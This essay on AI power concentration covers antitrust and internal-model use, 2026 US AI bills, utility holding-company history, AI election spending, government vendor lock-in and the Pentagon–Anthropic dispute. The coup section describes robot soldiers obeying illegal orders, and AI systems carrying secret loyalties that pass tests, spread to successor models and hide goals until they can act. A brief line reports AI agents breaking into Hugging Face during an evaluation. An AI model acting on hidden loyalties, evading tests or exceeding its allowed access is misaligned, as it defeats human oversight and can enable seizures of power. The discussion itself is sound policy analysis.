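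Serving customers is also less like selling copies of a program than the 2023 argument implies, because each request uses scarce chips. A long task can use a lot of them, so a developer with many customers needs many data centres. Several companies can survive in such a market by being better at different tasks or having different sources of computing.

The evidence so far suggests a small group of competitors, which makes the case for utility regulation weaker than it would be with a lasting monopoly. The case could become stronger if one developer gained a large lead and used it to build the next model faster.

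### Exclusive access to the best models

A model's influence doesn't depend on its sales. Forethought's Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that a few people could gain exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in areas such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy, and use it to seize power. If many groups had the same abilities, they could keep one another in check.

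Access to frontier AI could narrow if the number of developers falls because costs rise, one company pulls ahead, or a government merges their projects. It could also narrow if executives or officials reserve a developer's most powerful systems for themselves, perhaps citing security. Employees already use some models with fewer safeguards than the versions sold to the public. A chief executive who no longer needed most of those employees could stop them from using these models too.

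Developers have long used models internally before selling them. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and had not released it when Forethought published its report in April 2025. A delay of a few months matters more when AI progress is fast.

The most important internal use may be AI research. A developer can set thousands of copies of a finished model to work on the next one, writing code and running experiments. If the next model arrives sooner, it can speed up work on the one after that. Rivals see only the products the developer chooses to sell.

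Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and its internal model lets it progress 50 percent faster. After a year it would be ten months ahead, measured by the rival's rate of progress:

4 + (0.5 × 12) = 10

The lead would shrink if the rival automated its own research more effectively, or if both companies ran short of chips. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance of a much larger jump, in which better software alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automated AI research. The estimate is a judgement about the future, but such a jump could let a developer outpace its rivals before a court had finished defining the market.

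### Why antitrust and common carriage do not reach internal use

A developer might build the best model in the world without illegal contracts or mergers and keep it for research.

A plaintiff who accused the developer of monopolisation would first have to identify the market. An unsold model has no market share. If the developer already dominated the market for models on sale, the plaintiff could instead argue that internal research would protect that position. But section 2 allows an advantage gained through better research.

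A 1979 appeals court decision, *Berkey Photo v. Eastman Kodak*, shows how difficult such a case would be. Berkey, a rival camera maker, argued that Kodak should have warned competitors before launching a new pocket camera and film together, so that they could prepare. The court held that even a monopolist could generally keep its research to itself and enjoy the resulting lead. The same reasoning would protect a developer that used an unreleased model to design its successor.

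Refusal-to-deal law offers little more. Unlike the ski company in *Aspen Skiing*, this developer has no earlier dealings to break off, because it has never sold the model to anyone. In *Trinko*, the Supreme Court noted that Verizon did not offer the disputed services to the public. The essential facilities doctrine would also require proof that rivals could not practicably build an equivalent model, which would be hard to show while several companies were only months behind. European law also sets a much stricter test for access to an asset that a company built only for itself than for access to a platform that its owner has opened to others, as in the Android Auto ruling.

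Common carriage rules would not cover a model kept in-house, because they govern businesses that offer to serve the public. A railway that carries only its owner's coal is a private carrier and has no duty to carry a neighbour's. Congress could pass a law requiring the developer to offer the model to the public on equal terms, but that alone would not remove the developer's advantage. The developer could still run a million copies for its own research while a rival could afford only a thousand. A regulator would also have to limit the developer's own use or divide the computing capacity.

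The EU's Digital Markets Act has a similar gap, because it covers services with outside users and an internal model has none.

### Releasing a model to selected partners

Requiring a developer to release every powerful model could cause a different disaster, because a model that helps a bank find and repair weaknesses in its software can also help a criminal break in. Forethought itself expects developers to keep the most dangerous abilities from the public for safety reasons. Vipra and Korinek also note that intense competition may push developers to release products too early, and a company with fewer competitors may give more weight to the damage its models could do.

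Staged release is a compromise between releasing a model widely and keeping it in-house. In 2019 OpenAI published progressively larger versions of its GPT-2 language model over nine months while it watched for misuse. A developer can also begin with selected partners. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, through Project Glasswing. Besanson counts about 12 partners, including Google and Microsoft, at a time when Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers.

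The programme spread the model's defensive benefits beyond Anthropic, including to companies that compete with it. But Anthropic chose the partners, and a company left out may have more vulnerable software than a competitor that was included. Besanson would require a developer that restricts access in this way to publish its reasons, include everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and state the technical conditions for wider release. Anthropic had published a purpose for the programme and promised wider release once safeguards were ready.

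Antitrust law can also apply when a developer shares a model with partners. If a partner paid the developer to deny access to the partner's competitors, section 1 of the Sherman Act could cover that agreement. A model used only in-house involves no such agreement.

The choice of partners matters more for the concentration of power than the number of partners. Twelve large technology companies might help one another fix software without exposing an abuse by the developer. Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with several independent groups so that no small group has exclusive access to them. Independent auditors or a legislature's technical staff could use that access to check the developer's claims, under security rules that protect the model from theft.

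### What the federal bills of late 2026 would add

Some American lawmakers, concerned mainly with safety, want to regulate frontier models directly, so the government would not have to prove market power. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, which showed that a model can harm outsiders without any customer using it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for mandatory independent checks before both internal and external deployment (ARI 2026).

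Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors, seven weeks after it appeared as part of a longer discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks that covers "deployment and internal-use decisions" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The July bill therefore reached internal use, mainly by holding developers to their own written rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's later revision contains no binding federal safety standards.

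Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the requirement takes effect at release, so a developer that never released its model would not need approval. If officials refused approval, the refusal would keep the model from everyone except the developer, which could still use it.

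The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with internal use. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and a discussion draft soon afterwards. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

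Such a limit would restrict the process that could turn a short lead into a decisive one, which antitrust law does not do. It would not give rivals access to the leader's model. It would need to cover every frontier developer, because slowing only one would help the others, and the government could not easily apply it to a developer abroad.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, by which time the four-month lead in the earlier example would have grown to 13 months. But the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes these powers as a response to "a serious and immediate danger", which may not cover a developer that is quietly extending its lead.

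All three bills would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. By contrast, the Great American AI Act, the longer draft that preceded FRONTIER, included a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three bills.

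The executive branch was already restricting access without published standards. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says the Trump administration regularly prevents frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria". According to the Office of Rep. Liccardo, members of both parties asked the Commerce Department to explain the legal basis for an action affecting Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and its criteria for restoring access. In August, senators asked what standards the administration used to restrict a model's release or decide which customers could use it (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Published standards would give a developer a basis for going to court if officials blocked its model while approving a similar one from a company they favoured.

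## Company influence over government

An AI developer whose models need official approval has a reason to influence the people who grant it. Companies do this by lobbying, spending on elections, and supplying information to officials who know less about the technology. A company can also gain influence without persuading anyone, because a government that can't pay pensions or run its army without one supplier has to be careful about offending that supplier.

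Antitrust law exempts political persuasion by design, and the Constitution limits how far other American laws can restrict it. A government's dependence on a supplier is easier to address, because the government can often prevent it through the contracts it signs.

### Why antitrust law protects lobbying

In the early 1950s a group of eastern railways hired a publicity firm to turn the public against long-distance trucking, which was taking their business. The firm prepared material that appeared to come from independent citizens' groups. In Pennsylvania the campaign helped persuade the governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks.

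Truckers sued under the Sherman Act and lost in *Noerr* (1961). The Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't punish companies for seeking a law, even when they act together, deceive the public and want to destroy a competitor. The Constitution protects the right to petition the government, and the Court would not assume that Congress had limited that right in a law regulating business.

*Pennington* (1965) applied the same rule to lobbying of executive officials. A miners' union and several large coal companies had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a higher minimum wage at companies that sold coal to a federal power agency. Small mining companies said the purpose was to put them out of business.

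The Noerr-Pennington doctrine would protect three AI developers from antitrust liability if they jointly lobbied for a licensing rule only they could meet. The companies they shut out could not recover antitrust damages for the harm the rule caused.

The doctrine doesn't cover a sham, in which a company uses a government process to hurt a competitor and doesn't care about the result. In a 1972 case, trucking companies had allegedly opposed their rivals' applications for operating rights with or without grounds. Since 1993 the Court has treated a lawsuit as a sham only if no reasonable person could have expected it to succeed and the company meant to harm its rival through the process itself. An AI developer that filed one plausible safety objection to a competitor's model would be protected, but one that filed fifty groundless objections might face an antitrust suit.

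Companies get less protection from antitrust law when they try to influence private standards bodies than when they lobby government. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. Many state and local governments adopted that code as law, but the Supreme Court held in 1988 that the campaign was not immune from antitrust liability. An AI company that packed a vote on a private safety standard would risk the same liability.

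### Samuel Insull's pyramid

Congress once went much further than antitrust law to limit an industry's political power. *From Insull to Enron* (Cudahy and Henderson 2005) describes how Samuel Insull built up Chicago's electricity company. By the mid-1920s his main holding company, which existed to own shares in other companies, served customers in 32 states and accounted for about an eighth of the country's electricity and gas. State commissions regulated the local utilities, but nobody regulated the holding companies that controlled them.

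Holding companies let Insull control a great deal of other people's money. Suppose a local utility has $100 million of capital. It raised $80 million from bonds and preferred stock, which carry no votes, and $20 million from common stock, which does. Half of the common stock, or very slightly more, gives control of the whole utility for $10 million. A holding company can raise that $10 million in the same proportions, so half of its own common stock costs only $1 million. If a second holding company buys that stake, control costs $100,000:

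$100 million × (0.2 × 0.5)³ = $100,000

Here 0.2 is the share of each company's capital that carries votes, 0.5 is the share of votes needed for control, and the exponent is the number of companies in the chain. Cudahy and Henderson report that Insull directly controlled more than $500 million of investment with less than $30 million of equity, although they note that estimates vary widely.

Insull also courted public support. During the First World War he led Illinois's defence council, which recruited newspaper editors, ministers and civic groups to promote the war effort. After the war, the council's publicity staff went to work for the utilities. Insull also sold shares to customers, and the number of people in Illinois who owned utility securities rose from 50,000 in 1919 to nearly 500,000 in 1921. His publicist said this sent a message to "the utility-baiting politician".

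In 1926 Insull gave $125,000 in cash to the Senate campaign of Frank Smith, who chaired the state commission that regulated Insull's utilities. He also gave smaller sums to the leading Democrat and, apparently by accident, to a group that supported Smith's Republican opponent. Smith won the election, but the Senate refused to seat him.

The scandal helped prompt the Senate to order an FTC inquiry into utility holding companies in 1928. Over seven years, investigators documented inflated asset values, excessive charges to local utilities, and structures that kept state regulators from seeing what was going on. They also found that the industry had paid professors, pressed for changes to school textbooks, and supplied newspapers with ready-made editorials. According to the FTC's history, the *New York Times* ran five front-page headlines about ties between utilities and newspapers in May 1931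 alone.

The inquiry gave Congress a detailed, independent account of the industry. The FTC can still order companies to supply information without accusing them of breaking the law, and it used that power for its January 2025 report on cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers. It could study AI companies' lobbying and research funding in the same way, though courts might limit demands for the private records of political groups.

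### What the 1935 Act changed

By 1932 Insull's companies had collapsed and investors had lost heavily, which made reform much easier. The utilities still fought the bill that became the Public Utility Holding Company Act. Congress received thousands of protest telegrams, and Senator Hugo Black's investigators traced more than 14,000 of them to eleven locations, according to the encyclopedia entry *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*. Lobbyists had paid for nearly all of them and signed citizens' names without permission.

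The final Act required utility lobbyists to disclose their spending and aims. It also barred registered holding companies and their subsidiaries from contributing to candidates or parties at any level of government.

The main provisions of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 dealt with ownership. Holding companies had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could limit each one to a single region. Karst's *Public Utility Holding Company Act 49 Stat. 803 (1935)* describes the "death sentence" provision, which let the SEC dissolve a company that could not show within five years that it served an efficient local function. A compromise let some companies keep more than one neighbouring system.

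The Act generally allowed no more than two layers of holding companies above a local utility. In the earlier example, two layers would still let an investor with $100,000 control $100 million, so the SEC could also order a company to distribute votes more fairly among its investors.

The industry challenged the Act in court, and the Supreme Court did not uphold the break-up provisions until 1946. The SEC eventually broke up three groups that had controlled about half of the country's electricity generation into about 45 utilities. The average company's share of national generation fell from about a sixth to about a ninetieth.

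The break-ups did little to reduce market power, because local customers still had only one electricity company, but they ended groups that could lobby in dozens of states at once. *The great pyramids of America*, by Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues, found that pyramidal business groups were common in the 1930s, were attacked for their economic and political influence, and are virtually absent from the United States today. Historians dispute how common these groups were outside the utility industry and how much other New Deal laws contributed to their decline, but the 1935 Act was the main reason they disappeared from utilities.

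Congress weakened the Act in stages. It exempted the owners of certain small and renewable plants in 1978 and many wholesale generators in 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935*. In the 1990s the SEC counted only fourteen active registered holding companies and several hundred exempt ones. In *Testimony of Barry P. Barbash* (1995), Barbash told Congress that the SEC supported repeal as long as other regulators could still protect consumers.

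Congress repealed the Act in 2005. Federal and state regulators gained wider access to holding companies' records, but the Act's regional limits and its ban on political contributions ended.

### Which parts could Congress use today?

Constitutional law on political spending has changed greatly since 1935, so the Act's provisions on ownership would be easier to defend now than its provisions on politics.

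| Rule in the style of the 1935 Act | Would it survive if Congress applied it to AI companies? |
|---|---|
| Limits on what a company may own | Probably. The Supreme Court upheld the 1935 limits as regulation of interstate commerce |
| Ban on contributions to candidates | Probably. Federal law already bars corporate contributions to federal candidates, and the Court upheld that ban in 2003 |
| Ban on independent election spending | No. *Citizens United* (2010) protects a corporation's right to spend independently of a campaign |
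| Public reports by lobbyists | Probably. The Court upheld a federal lobbying disclosure law in 1954 |

The protection for independent spending leaves a large gap in contribution limits. Someone in Insull's position today could give a Senate candidate only $3,500 per election but any amount to a super PAC, a political committee that can spend without limit as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

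Even a regulated monopoly has a right to political speech. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a New York rule that stopped utilities from putting leaflets on controversial issues in customers' bills. Regulators can still refuse to let a utility charge customers for its lobbying. AI companies have no captive customers, but those with federal cost-reimbursement contracts can't bill the government for lobbying.

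Under a stricter rule, federal contractors may not contribute to federal candidates, parties or political committees. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the ban on contributions by individual contractors because of the risk that officials would trade contracts for money. The ban could cover any AI developer with a Pentagon contract. It doesn't stop the developer's executives or investors from spending their own money, and its effect on gifts to advocacy non-profits is less settled.

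If Congress broke up an AI company because of the candidates it supported, the company could argue that the law punished its speech. An ownership limit that applied to every company above a certain share of AI computing would be easier to defend.

### How FirstEnergy paid for a law

FirstEnergy, a holding company that owns electric utilities in Ohio and several other states, wanted public money for two loss-making nuclear plants that belonged to a subsidiary. Between 2017 and 2020 FirstEnergy and the subsidiary gave about $60 million to a non-profit that an Ohio politician, Larry Householder, secretly controlled. Householder used the money to help elect allies, who made him speaker of the Ohio House in January 2019.

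That July the legislature passed House Bill 6. It added charges to electricity bills to support the nuclear plants, subsidised two old coal plants, protected FirstEnergy's utility revenue and cut the state's requirements for renewable energy. Prosecutors valued the rescue at about $1.3 billion, more than $20 for every dollar that went to Householder's group. When opponents tried to force a referendum, the group spent some of its money to stop them.

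FirstEnergy also admitted paying $4.3 million to a company controlled by Sam Randazzo shortly before the governor appointed him to chair the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio. The commission later approved AEP Ohio's tariff for data centres.

Federal agents arrested Householder in July 2020. FirstEnergy agreed to pay a $230 million penalty in 2021. A jury convicted Householder in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to twenty years in prison. Legislators repealed the nuclear subsidy before customers had paid it, but customers kept paying for the coal plants until 2025.

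Prosecutors used bribery law against conduct that antitrust law could not reach. In 1991 the Supreme Court refused to make an exception to Noerr-Pennington antitrust immunity for corrupt dealings between companies and officials, partly because other laws already cover them. The prosecutors needed evidence that Householder had traded official action for money. If FirstEnergy had spent the same $60 million independently on campaign advertisements, without a deal, the spending could have been lawful.

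House Bill 6 also shows a danger in regulating AI companies like utilities. When a government sets a company's revenue, the company has more to gain from influencing the government. The danger is greater if a single official or commission can grant the company a financial benefit, and smaller if the rule only separates businesses and does not set prices.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). That is about 0.4 percent of the value of Nvidia's deal with Groq, so the industry could afford to spend far more.

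Most of the money came from two rival networks. One of the two, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm that invests in AI, gave it $25 million each. In January, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) had reported half that amount. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

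Public First wants stronger AI safeguards. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), its advocacy group said in June that it had raised $80 million. Anthropic gave $20 million of that. CNBC reports that both networks support some guardrails, including protections for children online.

Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) found that by late June, AI companies had received very little in return for their spending across 35 elections.

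The general election went badly for Leading the Future as well. Its affiliates spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Public First had mixed results. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that it spent $600,000 against a Colorado Republican who lost, but $960,000 on the primary campaign of an Alabama Republican who lost in November.

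Published success rates can mislead, because a super PAC can improve its record by backing candidates who are almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC network, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56 percent), for an overall success rate above 90 percent. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats.

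These results don't prove that the money had no effect. Democrats did well nationally, and many of the losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost by more without help. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some Democratic victories to anger over data centres. A donation to a safe incumbent may also buy goodwill. White argues that much of the crypto industry's leverage in Congress came from legislators' fear of its money. The losses should reduce that fear.

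Donors may get more influence per dollar in state elections, because states have passed most American AI laws and their campaigns usually cost less. Jenkins (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that both sides spent on some state races. Competition between the networks also provides little protection where their donors agree. For example, neither network has an obvious reason to support a candidate who wants to limit the size of every frontier developer.

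### When a government has only one supplier

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how a supplier can end up governing its customers. The danger is greatest when people need the service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions and have nowhere to appeal. A government agency can be in that position as easily as a small business.

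NASA tried to avoid depending on a single supplier by hiring both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's capsule had thruster failures on its first crewed flight in 2024, and NASA brought the crew home on a SpaceX capsule. Boeing's service still wasn't working in June 2025, when Elon Musk, during an argument with President Trump, said SpaceX would begin to retire its capsule. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, but it showed how much power a sole supplier can have over a government.

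Britain's Post Office depended on Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu. Courts convicted hundreds of innocent branch managers of theft and fraud, partly on the basis of Horizon's faulty figures. The Post Office still extended Fujitsu's contract several times, because its branches could not operate without Horizon and a replacement was not ready.

Government agencies can become dependent on a company's product after getting it free or at a steep discount. In 2021 Microsoft offered federal agencies a free trial of its more advanced security software. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2024 that many agencies later paid for it because removing it would have been expensive and disruptive. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their AI assistants for $1. Such offers save money at first and let agencies try several products,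 but an agency that rebuilds its work around one assistant may have little choice but to pay more when the price rises.

Software licences can also tie public bodies to a supplier. Under Microsoft's terms, a public body that moves to AWS or Google Cloud may have to pay for the same software again. An investigation led the CMA to propose giving Microsoft strategic market status. Adshead (2026) reports in *The £1,100 lock-in* that responses to that investigation mentioned a £60 million public-sector bill. Conduct rules on licensing could reduce such costs for every customer, whereas an agency's own contract can protect only that agency.

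### Contracts that let a government leave

The Pentagon divided its cloud work among several suppliers after a long dispute over a contract with just one. In 2019 it gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Amazon sued, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 before it had produced much. Under its replacement, worth up to $9 billion, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for individual jobs. In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

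Having several suppliers protects an agency less if they share a weakness. For example, two AI models that run in the same data centre could fail together. A supplier that has never handled the agency's work may also need months to take over. The agency could give its second supplier a tenth of the work, so that the supplier's staff learn the system and the supplier has a reason to keep spare capacity.

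A second supplier is more useful if the agency can easily move its work there, so the contract should give the agency its data, instructions, test results and records of past decisions in formats that another company can use. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to write AI contracts that protect them against lock-in, including by giving them rights to move data and models. An agency usually can't take a closed model with it when it changes suppliers, but it can keep the tests that show whether another model does the job.

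Contracts must give an agency enough time to replace a supplier that leaves. If a benefits agency needs 15 months to replace its AI system and the supplier leaves on three months' notice, the agency would have no system for a year. A better contract would make the supplier continue for 15 months at the existing price and help train the new supplier. The supplier could still break the contract and pay damages, so for essential services an agency also needs a system it can run itself.

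Updates give a supplier control over its software after delivery. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some that doctors and emergency services used. An AI developer could change a model's behaviour with an update that causes no crash, and an agency using the model might not notice for weeks. A contract can require the developer to give notice of updates, keep the tested version available, and let the agency try a new version before switching. Urgent security fixes need a faster process, since delaying them could leave the agency open to attack.

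An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has the strongest protection, because the developer can't change the model or switch it off remotely. But the agency must pay for the chips and hire staff to maintain the system, and the model may be less capable than the best closed one. The agency could use a closed model for daily work and keep the open one as an emergency substitute.

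These terms reduce a company's power over the government, but some of them also reduce the company's ability to refuse an abusive order. If a supplier can't withdraw a model or restrict its use, it can't stop officials from using the model to spy on their opponents. This tradeoff was part of the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude.

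## Control of AI by government officials

A head of state can't collect taxes, arrest opponents or fight a war alone. Soldiers, police officers and civil servants carry out the orders, and some may refuse an order they believe is illegal. AI systems that did these jobs and obeyed only a few leaders would remove that check.

Competition law doesn't apply to a government's use of its own AI systems, and utility-style regulation can give officials more control over the companies that supply those systems.

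### Why rulers depend on other people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar developed this argument in their 2025 report for Forethought. Davidson explained the background to Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, soldiers tend to support whichever side they expect to win, because few of them want to fight their own colleagues. Plotters seize radio stations and government buildings to make their victory look certain, and a small part of the army can succeed if the rest does nothing. But the new rulers still need the country to function. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana, where widespread discontent later led the military to return power to a more democratic government.

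In an executive coup, a sitting leader gradually removes the limits that courts and legislators impose, as happened in Venezuela. Davidson considers established democracies more vulnerable to this than to military coups. An American president would probably not get the army's help today, because soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. But robot soldiers would have whatever loyalties their makers gave them, and Davidson thinks current law might allow the government to program them to obey the president as commander-in-chief.

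In one of Forethought's scenarios, military officials hurry to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival country rises. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first if the two conflict, so the robots obey some illegal orders. Nobody needs to be planning a coup when the government buys the robots.

A developer's chief executive could also give AI systems a secret loyalty. These systems would behave normally in tests and pass the loyalty on to the models they helped build, until some of those models were running military equipment. Researchers have already built experimental models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

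### How capable would the AI have to be?

Forethought assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as military planning, public administration and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. If such AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain, Forethought estimates that companies could run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030. Each copy could work around the clock, about five times as long as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Governments would also have to use these systems in their armies and ministries.

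The full scenario is far beyond what current systems can do. Even a very capable AI model would need robots to control a street by force, and an army of robots needs factories, fuel and repairs. Until machines can do that work too, the people who do it could still strike. However, a leader might get much of the benefit sooner, because surveillance and censorship don't require robots. A secret police force that once needed thousands of people to read letters and listen to calls might need only a few dozen, which would make it easier to staff with loyal people.

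One objection is that AI could strengthen the check, because nobody can bribe a machine or threaten its family. A system that reliably refused illegal orders might be safer than a frightened conscript. Forethought accepts that there will be pressure to build AI that follows the law, but expects some leaders to oppose this and says it is hard to specify in advance what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis. The outcome depends on who writes the systems' instructions and who can check them.

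### Why competition law doesn't apply

The Sherman Act covers "persons", which include companies but not the federal government. In *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), a maker of mail sacks accused the US Postal Service of trying to monopolize their production. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the antitrust claim because the Postal Service was part of the government. The Pentagon is protected for the same reason, even if it buys every AI-controlled drone that American companies can make.

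States have a separate protection called state-action immunity. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), a raisin producer challenged a California programme that restricted sales to raise prices, and the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act didn't prevent a state from adopting such a policy. A private company that acts under a state policy is immune only if the state has clearly adopted the policy and actively supervises it. In 2015 the Court applied the supervision requirement to a North Carolina board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had tried to stop non-dentists from whitening teeth. A governor who used AI to watch opponents wouldn't need this immunity, because surveillance isn't a restraint of trade.

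EU competition law has a similar limit. In 2006 the Court of Justice held that Spain's public health service wasn't acting as a business when it bought medical supplies to provide free care.

### How regulation can add to official power

An official who grants licences can refuse to renew one, a commission that sets a company's prices can cut its income, and whoever allocates scarce electricity or chips can make a company wait for them. In 1972 President Richard Nixon predicted on tape that the *Washington Post* would have trouble renewing the licences for its television stations. Challengers, including associates of Nixon, soon contested the licences of its two Florida stations. The newspaper kept them after an expensive legal fight.

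Officials can also pressure companies without issuing a formal decision. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's insurance regulator had urged insurers to stop dealing with it and had offered to overlook unrelated violations in return. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that such pressure, if proved, would violate the First Amendment. It is often hard to prove, because a company that gives in to a private threat has little reason to reveal it.

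An AI developer that needed a new licence for each model would be in a weak position to criticise the agency that issued the licences. The developer would be safer with a licence that lasted until the agency proved a specific violation.

### Powers the US government already has

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept government orders and fill them before others. In 2020 President Trump used it to make General Motors produce ventilators. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report on the training of very large AI models, and Trump revoked that executive order in January 2025.

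The Act also lets the president control the civilian distribution of a scarce material essential to national defence, if the military can't otherwise get enough without causing serious hardship. If AI chips met that test, the president could decide which developers received them.

It is less clear whether the Act could make a developer drop its limits on how customers use a model. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and a developer could argue that those limits are part of its regular terms.

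The Commerce Department also decides who may export advanced AI chips. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences. The export-control law bars fees for licence applications, but a company that will need more licences has good reason not to sue. Congress also exempted export licensing from the usual statutory right to challenge an agency's decision in court.

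A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends this power to remote use. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It closes a gap that had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips without importing them. It also gives American officials more influence over cloud providers in other countries.

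### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government can also exclude a supplier as a security risk. In 2026 it used that power against Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. According to the largely undisputed account in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance with those limits in place, after 18 months of vetting.

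In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

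Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which implied that Claude was a danger to national security. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions, which implied that Claude was essential.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. The day after Hegseth signed the decision, Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memo had made the case for it, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new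 contract.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The accusation has a serious argument behind it, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a company that decides which lawful operations an army may carry out has gained political power. But the day before the accusation, Amodei had said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

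### Two courts reach opposite results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's actions 17 days later, writing that the ban appeared "designed to punish" the company. The Justice Department appealed (Tillman, 2026, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*).

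On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in San Francisco concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. Once the Pentagon has installed Claude, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The law also requires officials to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and Lin found no record of which alternatives they had considered. The Pentagon remained free to choose another AI supplier under the judgment.

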